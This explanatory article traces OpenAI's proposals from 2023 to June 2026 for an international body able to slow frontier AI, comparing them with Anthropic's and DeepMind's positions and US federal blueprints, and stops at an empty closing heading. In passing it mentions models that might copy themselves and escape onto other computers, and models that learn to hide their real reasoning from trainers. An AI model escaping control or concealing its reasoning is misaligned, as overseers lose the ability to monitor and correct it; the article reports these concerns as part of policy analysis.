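# OpenAI's June 2026 call for an international body able to slow frontier AI

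## Terms and OpenAI's earlier proposals, 2023 to May 2026

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They set out the company's plans for the next few years and, in one paragraph, called for an international organisation that would coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow the most advanced work "when needed". Four days earlier Anthropic, a rival company, had called for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development, and both companies filed for stock market listings at about the same time. Altman and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" in such an organisation. This is accurate about the organisation itself, which Altman had been asking for since May 2023. OpenAI was less consistent about slowing down. It raised the possibility in 2023, but Altman and his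 colleagues left it out of most of their proposals over the next three years.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. A lab first trains a model, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and then deploys it, which means letting people use it. The processing power involved is called "compute". A rule can apply to training or to deployment, and people who agree that AI needs restraint often disagree about which of the two to restrict.

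Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody has an agreed test for it, and definitions shift. A World Economic Forum podcast described AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything", which is much more demanding and comes close to what others call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across most cognitive work. Loose definitions would do more harm in a treaty than in conversation, because the parties have to agree on a trigger, the condition that starts a slowdown or a pause.

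Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors without people directing each step. The concern is that this could make AI progress too fast for governments to keep up. If a model can write the code and run the experiments that produce a better model, and the better model does the same work faster, progress no longer depends on how quickly human researchers think, and governments have less time to react to each new generation. OpenAI uses "automated AI researcher" for a system that carries out a growing share of AI research, which is a step toward recursive self-improvement but does not necessarily amount to it.

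Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. In 2023 OpenAI described how to make a superintelligence safe as an open research question. The usual argument for slowing down is that if capability grows faster than anyone's ability to align it, researchers will need the extra time a slowdown would give them.

A slowdown reduces the pace of frontier development, while a pause stops it for a time. To check compliance with a pause on training above some threshold, inspectors need to know whether anyone is training above it. Training continues during a slowdown, so inspectors would also need an agreed measure of how fast capability is growing, and no such measure is generally accepted.

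Nearly everyone who wants a world AI body compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The agency dates from 1957, and, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, it policed civilian nuclear energy even while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. The model appeals because rivals who did not trust each other still accepted a common inspectorate. However, the agency's record is imperfect. Quartz, reporting on a blog post in which OpenAI's co-founders proposed a similar body for AI, recalled that North Korea joined in 1974, later expelled the inspectors and left the agency in 1994. In 2019 Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, said it was having trouble keeping up with inspections because of budget cuts and because nuclear technology had become easier to get. The IAEA is also a rather poor model for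 slowing AI, because it exists to keep civilian nuclear work from feeding weapons programmes and has never had the job of deciding how fast nuclear technology may advance.

### The pause letter and Altman's reply

The public demand for a pause came before OpenAI had proposed any international body. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and two of the best-known researchers in the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By early May the institute, a non-profit, had counted 27,565 signatures. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

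Labs and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Work on less powerful systems could continue. The signatories also asked for new regulatory authorities and tracking of large pools of computing power, but they did not propose an international agency. Fortune (2023) pointed out that they had not explained how anyone would verify the pause.

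The letter quoted a recent OpenAI post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which had suggested that at some point the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had therefore already raised the possibility of a slowdown by agreement before the letter appeared, and the two sides disagreed about when it should happen.

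Altman gave his answer on 16 May 2023, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked him whether labs should stop for six months. Altman replied that OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, that it was not training GPT-5, and that it had no plans to start in the next six months. He still thought the letter framed the issue wrongly, and asked whether everyone would pause for another six months when the first six ran out. He preferred audits, safety standards and red teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its faults) to what he called a "calendar clock pause". But he expected that OpenAI would sometimes find something it did not understand and need to stop, though it had not done so yet.

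The signatories wanted a pause to start on a set date regardless of the evidence, while Altman wanted a finding to trigger it. His version avoids the question of what happens after six months, but in that exchange he left the finding to the company training the model, which has the strongest commercial reason not to make it.

Several people in the room thought neither kind of pause would happen. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that the rest of the world would not wait and that adversaries were moving ahead. Senator Cory Booker said that there was no body to enforce a pause and that "nobody's pausing". Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause was not realistic. He said he had signed to call attention to how serious the problems were, and that he wanted to halt deployment to a hundred million people or more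 without outside review. No pause happened. Six months after the letter, which by then had more than 30,000 signatures, its organiser, the physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that tech executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

If a pause would fail because nobody can enforce it, as Booker objected, someone who thinks a pause may one day be necessary has a reason to first create a body that can enforce it. Altman came close to this position at the same hearing. When Senator Dick Durbin asked how a new American agency could deal with AI built outside the United States, Altman asked to respond. He said the United States should lead and act first, but that to be effective "we do need something global". He acknowledged that this sounded naive, and cited the IAEA as a precedent.

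Altman also offered a mechanism, which most of the later versions lack. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips. Few chips are good enough, the supply chain is narrow, and the United States has power over the companies in it. Altman thought this gave Washington a way to set international standards that other countries would need to join. The argument holds only while the supply chain stays narrow and the United States keeps that power, and it makes the international body a means of exercising American power.

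Altman's proposal for the United States was more specific. He wanted an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. It would test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check compliance. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had the approach to AGI in mind and did not think the models of 2023 called for such a scheme. Asked what could go wrong with an agency, he first named the danger that it would slow American industry so much that China or somebody else moved ahead. That same afternoon, he also treated slowing down as something OpenAI might some day have to do.

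### "Governance of superintelligence", May 2023

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which remained the company's fullest version of the idea for three years. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed that any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, should answer to an international authority similar to the IAEA.

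The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a lab deployed a system, and set how securely the lab had to guard it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested tracking compute and energy use, since a very large training run is hard to conduct without a lot of both. They wanted the authority to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and to leave questions, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would face no licences or audits of this kind.

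The post names no member states and does not mention China or American leadership. Any effort above a certain size would come under the authority, wherever it was located. The post suggests that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the authority might one day require, and that individual countries could then put those parts into law.

They raised the possibility of slowing development under a separate heading from the inspectorate's powers, as part of coordination among the leading efforts. They gave two examples of such coordination. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of, or the leading efforts could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit the growth of capability at the frontier "to a certain rate per year". The second is a slowdown in the strict sense, and in one respect it is more definite than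 anything in the June 2026 essay, because it specifies what the parties would limit and over what period. It does not give the rate or the unit for measuring capability.

They did not want to stop superintelligence altogether. They argued that trying to would be risky and difficult, since the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders keeps rising. Stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work.

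There is some tension between this argument and the annual limit. A limit on the frontier has to bind only the few organisations with enormous data centres, and tracking compute and electricity might be enough to watch them. A complete halt has to bind everybody, including people who could one day build the same thing cheaply. It is therefore coherent to think a limit feasible and a halt hopeless. But as costs fall, more organisations each year can reach the level at which the limit was meant to hold the frontier, so the limit also becomes harder to enforce, though more slowly. This kind of limit therefore works best early, whereas Altman, Brockman and Sutskever expected the authority itself to be needed "eventually".

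### A coalition of democracies, 2024 and 2025

A year later, Altman's emphasis had moved to rivalry with China. On 25 July 2024 he published "Who will control the future of AI?" in The Washington Post. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) quotes passages in which he described a choice between a world where the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one where authoritarian states use it to cement their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He warned that the American lead was far from guaranteed and noted that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

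Altman wanted an American-led global coalition with four tasks, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024). The first was security, to stop hackers from stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training data. The second was building many more data centres and power plants. The third, "commercial diplomacy", covered export controls and rules on which chips, training data and code could go into data centres around the world. In his 2023 Senate testimony, he had wanted to use leverage over chips to draw other countries into common standards. Now he also wanted to use it to decide who received the hardware.

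Global governance came fourth. Altman recalled that he had spoken of something akin to the IAEA, and added a second model, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN, which the US government set up in 1998, coordinates the internet's system of addresses and inspects nobody, whereas the IAEA sends inspectors into countries that might be cheating. Altman did not choose between the two models, and the published extracts give the proposed body no power to audit or restrict a lab.

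He called for a coalition of democracies led by the United States, and according to Maginative's *Sam Altman Advocates for U.S. Leadership in AI Development*, he also stressed the need to include the global south and nations that earlier technologies had left behind. He presented China as the opponent. This is inconsistent with the IAEA comparison, since China belongs to the IAEA and the agency's value depends on having rivals as members. The proposal also no longer included the annual limit on capability. Two of its four tasks were meant to keep the coalition ahead and to build more, faster.

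Altman kept the new tone when he testified in the Senate again in May 2025, asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his 2023 testimony, in which he had urged Congress to license and audit the most capable models. The comparison is fair but slightly overstates the change. Altman had also warned in 2023 that rules might let China get ahead, and by 2025 that warning had become his main message.

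In late 2025, OpenAI issued recommendations that described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic. According to the news app Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*, OpenAI asked frontier labs to adopt shared safety principles and combined experimental alignment research with an option to slow development. It also forecast that AI systems would be capable of very small scientific discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones by 2028. A news app's summary is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own wording, but it suggests that OpenAI had returned to the idea of slowing development some months before the June essay.

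### Davos and New Delhi, early 2026

In January 2026 the heads of two other frontier labs, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, publicly discussed slowing down, and both said that no lab could do it alone. They were sharing a session at the World Economic Forum in Davos on what would follow the arrival of AGI. Amodei thought that models might be six to twelve months from doing everything a software engineer does, from start to finish, after which the question would be how fast the loop of self-improvement closed. Hassabis expected a longer wait, but said that "a slightly slower pace" would still be good, so that society could get the transition right. According to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, he added that this would require some coordination between companies. Amodei conceded that he preferred Hassabis's timeline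 to his own.

Amodei himself raised the question of why not simply slow down to that pace. His answer, quoted by The AI Daily Brief, was that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology about as quickly. According to *The Day After AGI*, Digital Watch's summary of the session, both men stressed global cooperation on AI governance and safety standards throughout.

Hassabis went further in a separate interview that week. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, explaining that he had always hoped the leading efforts would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near. The Future of Life Institute had asked in 2023 for a pause by all key actors. Hassabis was now prepared to support something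 close to it, provided the other companies were already willing. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduced his reply, was subtitled "A CERN for AI", after the multinational particle physics laboratory in Europe.

Hassabis was describing an obstacle among companies, and a handful of chief executives could in principle agree among themselves if competition law let them. Amodei's concern was with states. If he is right, a slowdown cannot start without China, because the pace of its developers limits how much others can slow down. An agreement among American labs would not be enough, and neither would a coalition of democracies like the one Altman had proposed in 2024. The CERN for AI that Hassabis had in mind would bring the leading efforts together to do research, but it would not by itself restrain a state that stayed outside it.

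Altman mentioned the IAEA again on 19 February 2026, in a speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. By the end of 2028, he said, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, though he acknowledged that OpenAI could be wrong about this. He said regulation and safeguards were urgently needed. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally.

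Altman singled out one new power for the body, the ability to respond rapidly when circumstances change. An inspectorate with a fixed rulebook suits a technology that changes slowly, but Altman was predicting that AI would change quickly. He did not say what a rapid response would involve. It could mean ordering a lab to stop or convening a meeting.

Altman did not say who would belong, either. But he moved away from the American-led coalition of 2024, warning that concentrating the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin. He was speaking in India, which he described as well placed to shape AI as well as build it. He did not ask for a slower pace. He urged India to move quickly and defended what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each more capable system in turn so that society has time to use it, understand it and decide what to do next. He said this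 had been "working surprisingly well so far". On this view, society adapts to the pace of the labs. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported the speech under a headline about a "global AI regulator", though Altman had described something less firm.

### April and May 2026

OpenAI published its next policy document, the 13-page "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", on 6 April 2026. It dealt largely with economic policy. On safety, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) reported proposals that the US government prepare playbooks for containing dangerous AI systems after their release, and that policymakers create a channel for companies to report safety incidents. Neither that article nor Goldman's longer account, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), mentions a world body or a slowdown.

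Five weeks later OpenAI made its most concrete proposal since 2023. On 13 May Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, briefed reporters in Washington, hours before President Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing. He said OpenAI would support a US-led global governance body for AI, with China as a member. According to Bloomberg's report of the briefing, carried by Claims Journal as *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane argued that AI goes beyond the usual trade disputes and that the United States should use its lead to build something global.

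Lehane's proposal differed from the earlier ones in its membership. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had named no countries in 2023, and in 2024 Altman had presented China as the power to beat. Lehane kept the American leadership of the 2024 version but said China might "potentially participate" in the same body. Beijing might refuse to join on those terms, and Bloomberg's report does not address that difficulty.

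He was vaguer about the body's powers. It could resemble the IAEA, which he described as setting global safety standards for nuclear energy to prevent the spread of weapons. One way to start would be to connect the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other governments are setting up, an idea OpenAI had already floated in Washington. This is a practical first step because several of these offices already exist. Linking them would let them compare methods and results, but would not by itself give any of them the right to enter a foreign lab or restrict what it may release, powers OpenAI had wanted for the authority it proposed in 2023.

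Some newspapers made the plan sound more developed than it was. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, listed the body's reported functions as safety benchmarks for advanced models, the sharing of information about risks, and common policies on high-risk deployments. None of these is in the Bloomberg text that Claims Journal published, so the list is best treated as the newspaper's interpretation. The word "watchdog" is also the newspaper's.

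Besides proposing the global body, Lehane said OpenAI wanted the United States to require government researchers to evaluate cutting-edge models, so that they could test the models in a classified setting. The Trump administration was then preparing an executive order that leaned towards voluntary review, and White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. But Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model might pose a global cyber risk had unsettled the White House's thinking. Before the delegation left for Beijing, officials said they would explore a new channel for regular talks with China about AI.

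Bloomberg's report does not indicate that Lehane wanted the body to be able to slow frontier AI. Altman and Pachocki added that ability to the proposal 26 days later.

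## What OpenAI's essay of 8 June 2026 said

Altman and Pachocki devoted most of their essay to who should benefit from AI. The international organisation takes up four sentences, fewer than a hundred words. The essay circulated under two titles. On OpenAI's page it is called "Built for broad benefit: our plan". NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* gave the title as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", and TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* used the same opening words. The policy on slowing down does not seem to have changed with the title, since the sentence reporters quoted that week is identical to the one on OpenAI's page.

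### From electricity to coordination

Altman and Pachocki began by describing electricity's arrival in a rural American town in the 1920s. Before then, people hauled water, washed clothes by hand and ended much of their day at dark. Access spread unevenly, and the first benefits were practical, such as lighting, pumps and refrigeration. The larger benefits came later, as people found new uses for the power. Average lifespan rose by about 23 years over the period, which they attributed partly to electrification. They expect AI to follow a similar course, and they want everyone to be able to use as much of it as they need.

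The comparison works better for access than for danger. Altman and Pachocki went on to predict, roughly, that AI would design better AI, whereas a power station cannot design a better power station. They addressed risk in a footnote about cars, which societies made broadly beneficial by adding seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests, without having to stop people from driving. OpenAI calls this kind of preparation "resilience", which is one of the things a slowdown is meant to protect. But people were driving long before most of those protections existed. That history supports OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and adapting as it goes. It is less useful to someone who thinks the first serious failure of a very capable AI might be impossible to correct.

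Altman and Pachocki next said they did not want power to collect in a few companies, governments or individuals, and they thought a future in which many people hold power would be safer. They did not discuss whether this was compatible with creating an organisation able to slow every frontier lab, which would itself be powerful. The two may be reasonably compatible, because such a body would restrain the few companies that already hold most of the capability. But a slowdown could also protect those companies' lead by making it harder for newcomers to catch up.

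They then rejected the idea of automating everything, which they thought would be unfulfilling as well as dangerous. They said people should set the direction, weigh the trade-offs and decide "what is worth doing". Their argument for coordination started from the belief that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. They saw alignment as a hard research problem too, so the people working on it would need AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. In their view, faster progress would make human judgement and public coordination more important.

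Altman and Pachocki gave no data for the forecast about pace, although Anthropic had published internal figures on the same subject four days earlier. The forecast alone does not justify an international body, because a company that expected its own research to get ahead of alignment could slow down by itself. The argument also depends on competition, whose commercial and national incentives Altman and Pachocki called "hard to escape". That remark, probably the most candid in the essay, applies to OpenAI as much as to its rivals.

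### The paragraph on an international organisation

The four sentences commit OpenAI to rather little. Altman and Pachocki expected coordination to become more important, and believed that an international organisation should "ultimately" help coordinate the leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. They wrote that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, and their only example of such action was slowing frontier development. In their wording, "the world" takes the action and the organisation makes it possible. That would fit an agency that orders labs to slow down equally as well as a small secretariat that publishes assessments and hosts the meetings at which governments decide.

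OpenAI was more specific about what might be slowed. It referred to "frontier development", which includes training, so a rule that only delayed the release of finished models would fall short of what it described. It did not mention a pause, an option Anthropic had asked for.

Altman and Pachocki wanted the body to be able to slow frontier AI "when needed", so that resilience, safety and alignment could keep pace. Presumably that means when one of the three has fallen behind. But there is no agreed way to measure how far alignment lags capability, and resilience, which covers everything from hospitals to courts, is even harder to measure. They also did not say who would decide when slowing was needed. If that were disputed, the labs would presumably carry on training.

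The essay names no members for the body. Lehane had said less than four weeks earlier that China might take part, but the essay mentions neither China nor American leadership. The phrase "AI effort" could mean a company or a state project, so it is unclear whether governments or companies would join. Membership affects what the body could do, because a treaty among governments binds companies only through each country's own law.

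The essay also gave the organisation no legal powers, and it left out the inspections and audits that OpenAI's founders had proposed in 2023. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* therefore made the proposal sound firmer than it was, since the essay did not explain how anyone would check that a lab or a country had slowed down. This was a serious omission because the essay gave competition as the reason for creating the body, and a lab that fears its rivals will not slow down just because they promise to.

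The essay does not commit OpenAI to slowing down, either alone or at the organisation's request. Altman (2026) had come closer to such a commitment six weeks earlier in *Our principles*, where he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That statement concerns OpenAI's own work, but it is only an expectation and sets no condition that anyone could hold the company to.

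In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, if necessary by slowing or stopping development or deployment. Altman and Pachocki had made no such promise in the June essay. That summer, after a security incident involving its own agents, the company had already paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI could evidently slow part of its own work without waiting for an international body, at least briefly and when the danger was inside its own systems.

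### Three goals, one of them a faster researcher

Directly after the paragraph on slowing down, Altman and Pachocki listed the company's three main goals. The first was to build an automated AI researcher that would remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". The second was to accelerate the economy through scientific progress and higher productivity, and to try to ensure that people shared the gains widely. The third was to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

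They presented these as the work of OpenAI's third phase. The company did research in the first phase and became a product company in the second. In the third, it would make advanced AI abundant, cheap and easy to use. The phrase "personal AGI" puzzled some readers, and Gizmodo added "whatever that means". When asked the previous autumn when AGI would arrive, Altman himself had complained that the term had become "hugely overloaded", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

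A slowdown need not do much damage to the goals for the economy and for personal AGI, because it would apply to the frontier, and the labs could go on making existing models cheaper and putting them to use. Altman and Pachocki wrote that frontier capability was only part of the job and that the bigger task was turning it into tools people can use. A longer wait for stronger models would have some downside, but much of the benefit they described comes from wider access.

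The automated researcher is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* observed that the call to slow down "sits somewhat awkwardly" beside such ambitious aims. According to OpenAI's essay, AI that does AI research will soon set the pace of progress, and OpenAI's first goal is to build that AI. If it succeeds, a slowdown becomes more necessary, and probably also harder to arrange, because every other lab will want the same advantage. OpenAI had predicted a few days earlier that early self-improvement would increase the competitive pressure on developers and nations.

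OpenAI's reply is that alignment work needs an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki thought their researchers would need AIs working alongside them to make enough progress, and in September OpenAI added that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. The argument is reasonable, because if people cannot solve alignment without help, they could do little with the extra time from a slowdown that also denied them AI assistance. One might then want to build the automated researcher first and slow down afterwards, so that it could work on safety while capability grew more slowly.

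But that plan requires the lab to trust the system with alignment research before anyone has solved alignment, and to keep it on that work when the same skills would produce a more capable model and a commercial advantage. Altman and Pachocki did not say how OpenAI would divide the system's time. The company conceded in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it could not assume alignment and safety would "keep pace". The June essay uses the same phrase to describe the purpose of slowing down.

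OpenAI also published some evidence of what happens when a lab restricts part of its research. On 7 August it found early signs that a model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved work on it into more secure surroundings. Over the following week, the number of chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Researchers had largely moved the chips to other models, whose allotment rose by 17.2 per cent, making up about 85 per cent of the loss. The figures cover one company over one week, and OpenAI was trying to tighten security, not reduce its overall pace. Still, they suggest that an agreement to slow one kind of work would have to settle how labs may use the freed chips. Otherwise, labs might use them to improve something else. OpenAI's reply would look much stronger if labs used them for alignment.

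An agreement could thus allow both the researcher and a slowdown if it limited capability research and left alignment research free. But inspectors would have to tell the two kinds of research apart inside a lab, often in the same code and on the same machines.

### The forecast for March 2028

OpenAI had already set a target date for the automated researcher. In an October 2025 livestream, Pachocki presented a plan for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The autonomous researcher would be able to run research projects independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Altman called it a "true automated AI researcher" and warned that OpenAI might totally fail to build one.

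Pachocki also presented a five-layer safety plan, ranging from a system's values to the security of everything around it. One research area in the plan was chain-of-thought faithfulness. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI proposed to leave parts of it unsupervised during training, because a model that learns to produce reasoning its trainers like may stop revealing how it actually reaches its answers. In the same presentation, Altman put the company's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion, for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. The June essay includes none of this detail on safety or cost.

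Altman and Pachocki now described an "internal belief" that in March 2028, the month of the October target, AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder took this as a retreat from full autonomy, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The wording was softer, but the October statement was a target and the June statement a forecast, and a company can sensibly aim for more than it expects to achieve. The automated researcher was also still the first of the three goals.

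By September OpenAI was still aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028 and reported strong progress towards it. It also reported that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) described the 2028 system as able to choose its own research questions, but OpenAI now wrote of a researcher working "under human supervision". The company seems to have promised somewhat less independence than before.

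The September figures fit the word "tandem" fairly well. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. Yet people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as these measures, because the work hardest to automate becomes the new bottleneck.

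Even the softer June forecast left little time, since March 2028 was 21 months after the essay. Altman and Pachocki gave a month for the automated researcher but no date beyond "ultimately" for the organisation that might have to slow it down.

### The federal blueprint of 2 June

Six days before the essay, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page paper on how it wanted the United States to govern frontier AI. The paper is far more detailed than the essay and fills some of the essay's gaps at the national level.

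Its first proposal is "reverse federalism", OpenAI's term for letting states write rules first and having Congress then adopt what those rules have in common. The federal rules would be modeled on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Companies would have to test for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, guard unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers. Once these rules were in place, Congress would preempt, or override, state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still legislate on matters such as electricity and the protection of young people.

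OpenAI's second proposal was to make the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a permanent and better-funded body. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, so the decision would remain the developer's. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

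OpenAI also wanted CAISI to treat recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority, and acknowledged that policymakers had no reliable way to measure progress towards it. CAISI would develop measures with the labs, academics, security agencies and foreign partners. Assessors it had certified would periodically check the labs' figures and look at highly capable models used inside companies. The checks on internal models matter most for the June essay, because an automated researcher can speed up AI development without going on sale, and a test before public release would come too late.

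The third proposal was a government-wide preparation programme that would fund defences against cyber and biological attacks and ban frontier models that have not been evaluated from federal systems.

OpenAI held that democratic processes, not any single lab, company or interest group, should decide how fast AI advances, and that CAISI should supply the information. This partly provides a trigger for a slowdown, but the blueprint gives no agency the power to slow development in response to that information. In the same week that OpenAI called for a world able to slow frontier development, it was asking Congress to leave the national evaluator without the power to stop a release. In 2023 Altman had asked for an American agency that could grant and revoke licences.

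There is an argument for the weaker version. The policy writer Dean Ball thought that having a civilian agency do the testing, mostly without classified material, was the way to keep it from turning into a licensing regime. A defender of OpenAI could add that an elected government, rather than a testing office, should make a decision as large as slowing frontier AI. That division of labour is fair, but the blueprint covers only the testing office's part.

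In the international passages, OpenAI called on "democratic nations" to develop compatible rules and coordinate their responses to serious incidents, a narrower membership than the essay implies. It hoped that the network of national AI safety institutes would in time help governments assess whether developers were carrying out agreed safeguards, which is more than the essay offers on verification. It also wanted tighter export controls to preserve the American lead in computing, and described that lead as a safety strategy. Within four weeks, OpenAI had spoken of a body that might include China, of cooperation among democracies, and of coordinated action by "the world". In July, Lehane (2026) returned to American leadership in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presenting reverse federalism as groundwork for a US-led global framework.

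### The Institute for Security and Technology's critique

On 18 June the Institute for Security + Technology published a copy of the blueprint annotated by Fatima Faisal Khan. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, asked what the plan would need in order to work, and concluded that most of it did not exist yet. Many commentators had instead asked why OpenAI wrote the blueprint.

She was most worried that Congress might override state rules before the federal ones could function. Congress can override state law in one vote, but the tests, measures and qualified auditors will take years to produce. SB 53, which was already in force, could be lost in the meantime. OpenAI did write that preemption should come with a comprehensive federal framework in place, and it proposed to build up CAISI in stages. But the blueprint does not tie preemption to working tests, and a framework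 can become law long before anyone can run the tests it requires.

Neither recursive self-improvement nor loss of control has an accepted measure, and Khan pointed out that OpenAI had made both central to its plan. OpenAI also left "severe risk" undefined, although the rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. To show how long definitions can take, she cited a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

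Khan also objected to how the measures would be developed. CAISI would write them with the labs, using figures the labs supplied, and she argued that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement defines what counts as dangerous. She accepted that the labs' help is hard to avoid, since they employ most of the experts, but she wanted published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say. An international organisation would have a worse version of this problem. It would need some such measure to tell when to slow development, and a Chinese lab would have little reason to accept one that American companies had helped to write.

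Khan doubted that the mandatory evaluation would bind anyone. If the evaluator cannot withhold permission, she wrote, it is in practice a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule. The deadline makes this worse, because a model is released untested if CAISI is too overloaded to finish in time. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, and she expected the cost of hiring scarce experts to limit CAISI more than computing power would. She suggested more money, or a limited extension when CAISI runs late. Because there are only about five frontier labs, she also thought government staff might do the assessments themselves, faster and more independently than auditors whom the labs pay. Liability would remain, but a court case cannot undo a catastrophe. Anthropic's federal framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse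 a release.

OpenAI had asked for legal certainty so that labs could work together on safety. Khan read this as a request for protection from antitrust law, and warned that competitors could use it to coordinate on when to release models and at what level of capability. Such coordination harms competition in an ordinary market, but it is also close to what companies would do in an agreed slowdown. A law as narrow as Khan wanted might therefore leave the labs unable to arrange a slowdown without a government.

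The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, was less critical in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He found the document highly reasonable and better than he had expected, though he shared the worry about preemption and thought fines of a million dollars far too small. In response to the complaint that CAISI could not block anything, he argued that if an evaluation turned out badly enough, the White House and the security agencies would act whether or not a law required them to, and the major labs would understand what the government wanted.

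He may well be right about Washington. But this safeguard depends on officials who could choose to do nothing, and Mowshowitz himself worried that the government would enforce the rules selectively or not at all. A foreign government deciding whether to slow its own labs would have no better assurance that American labs would stop.

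## Anthropic's paper of 4 June 2026 and how the two proposals differ

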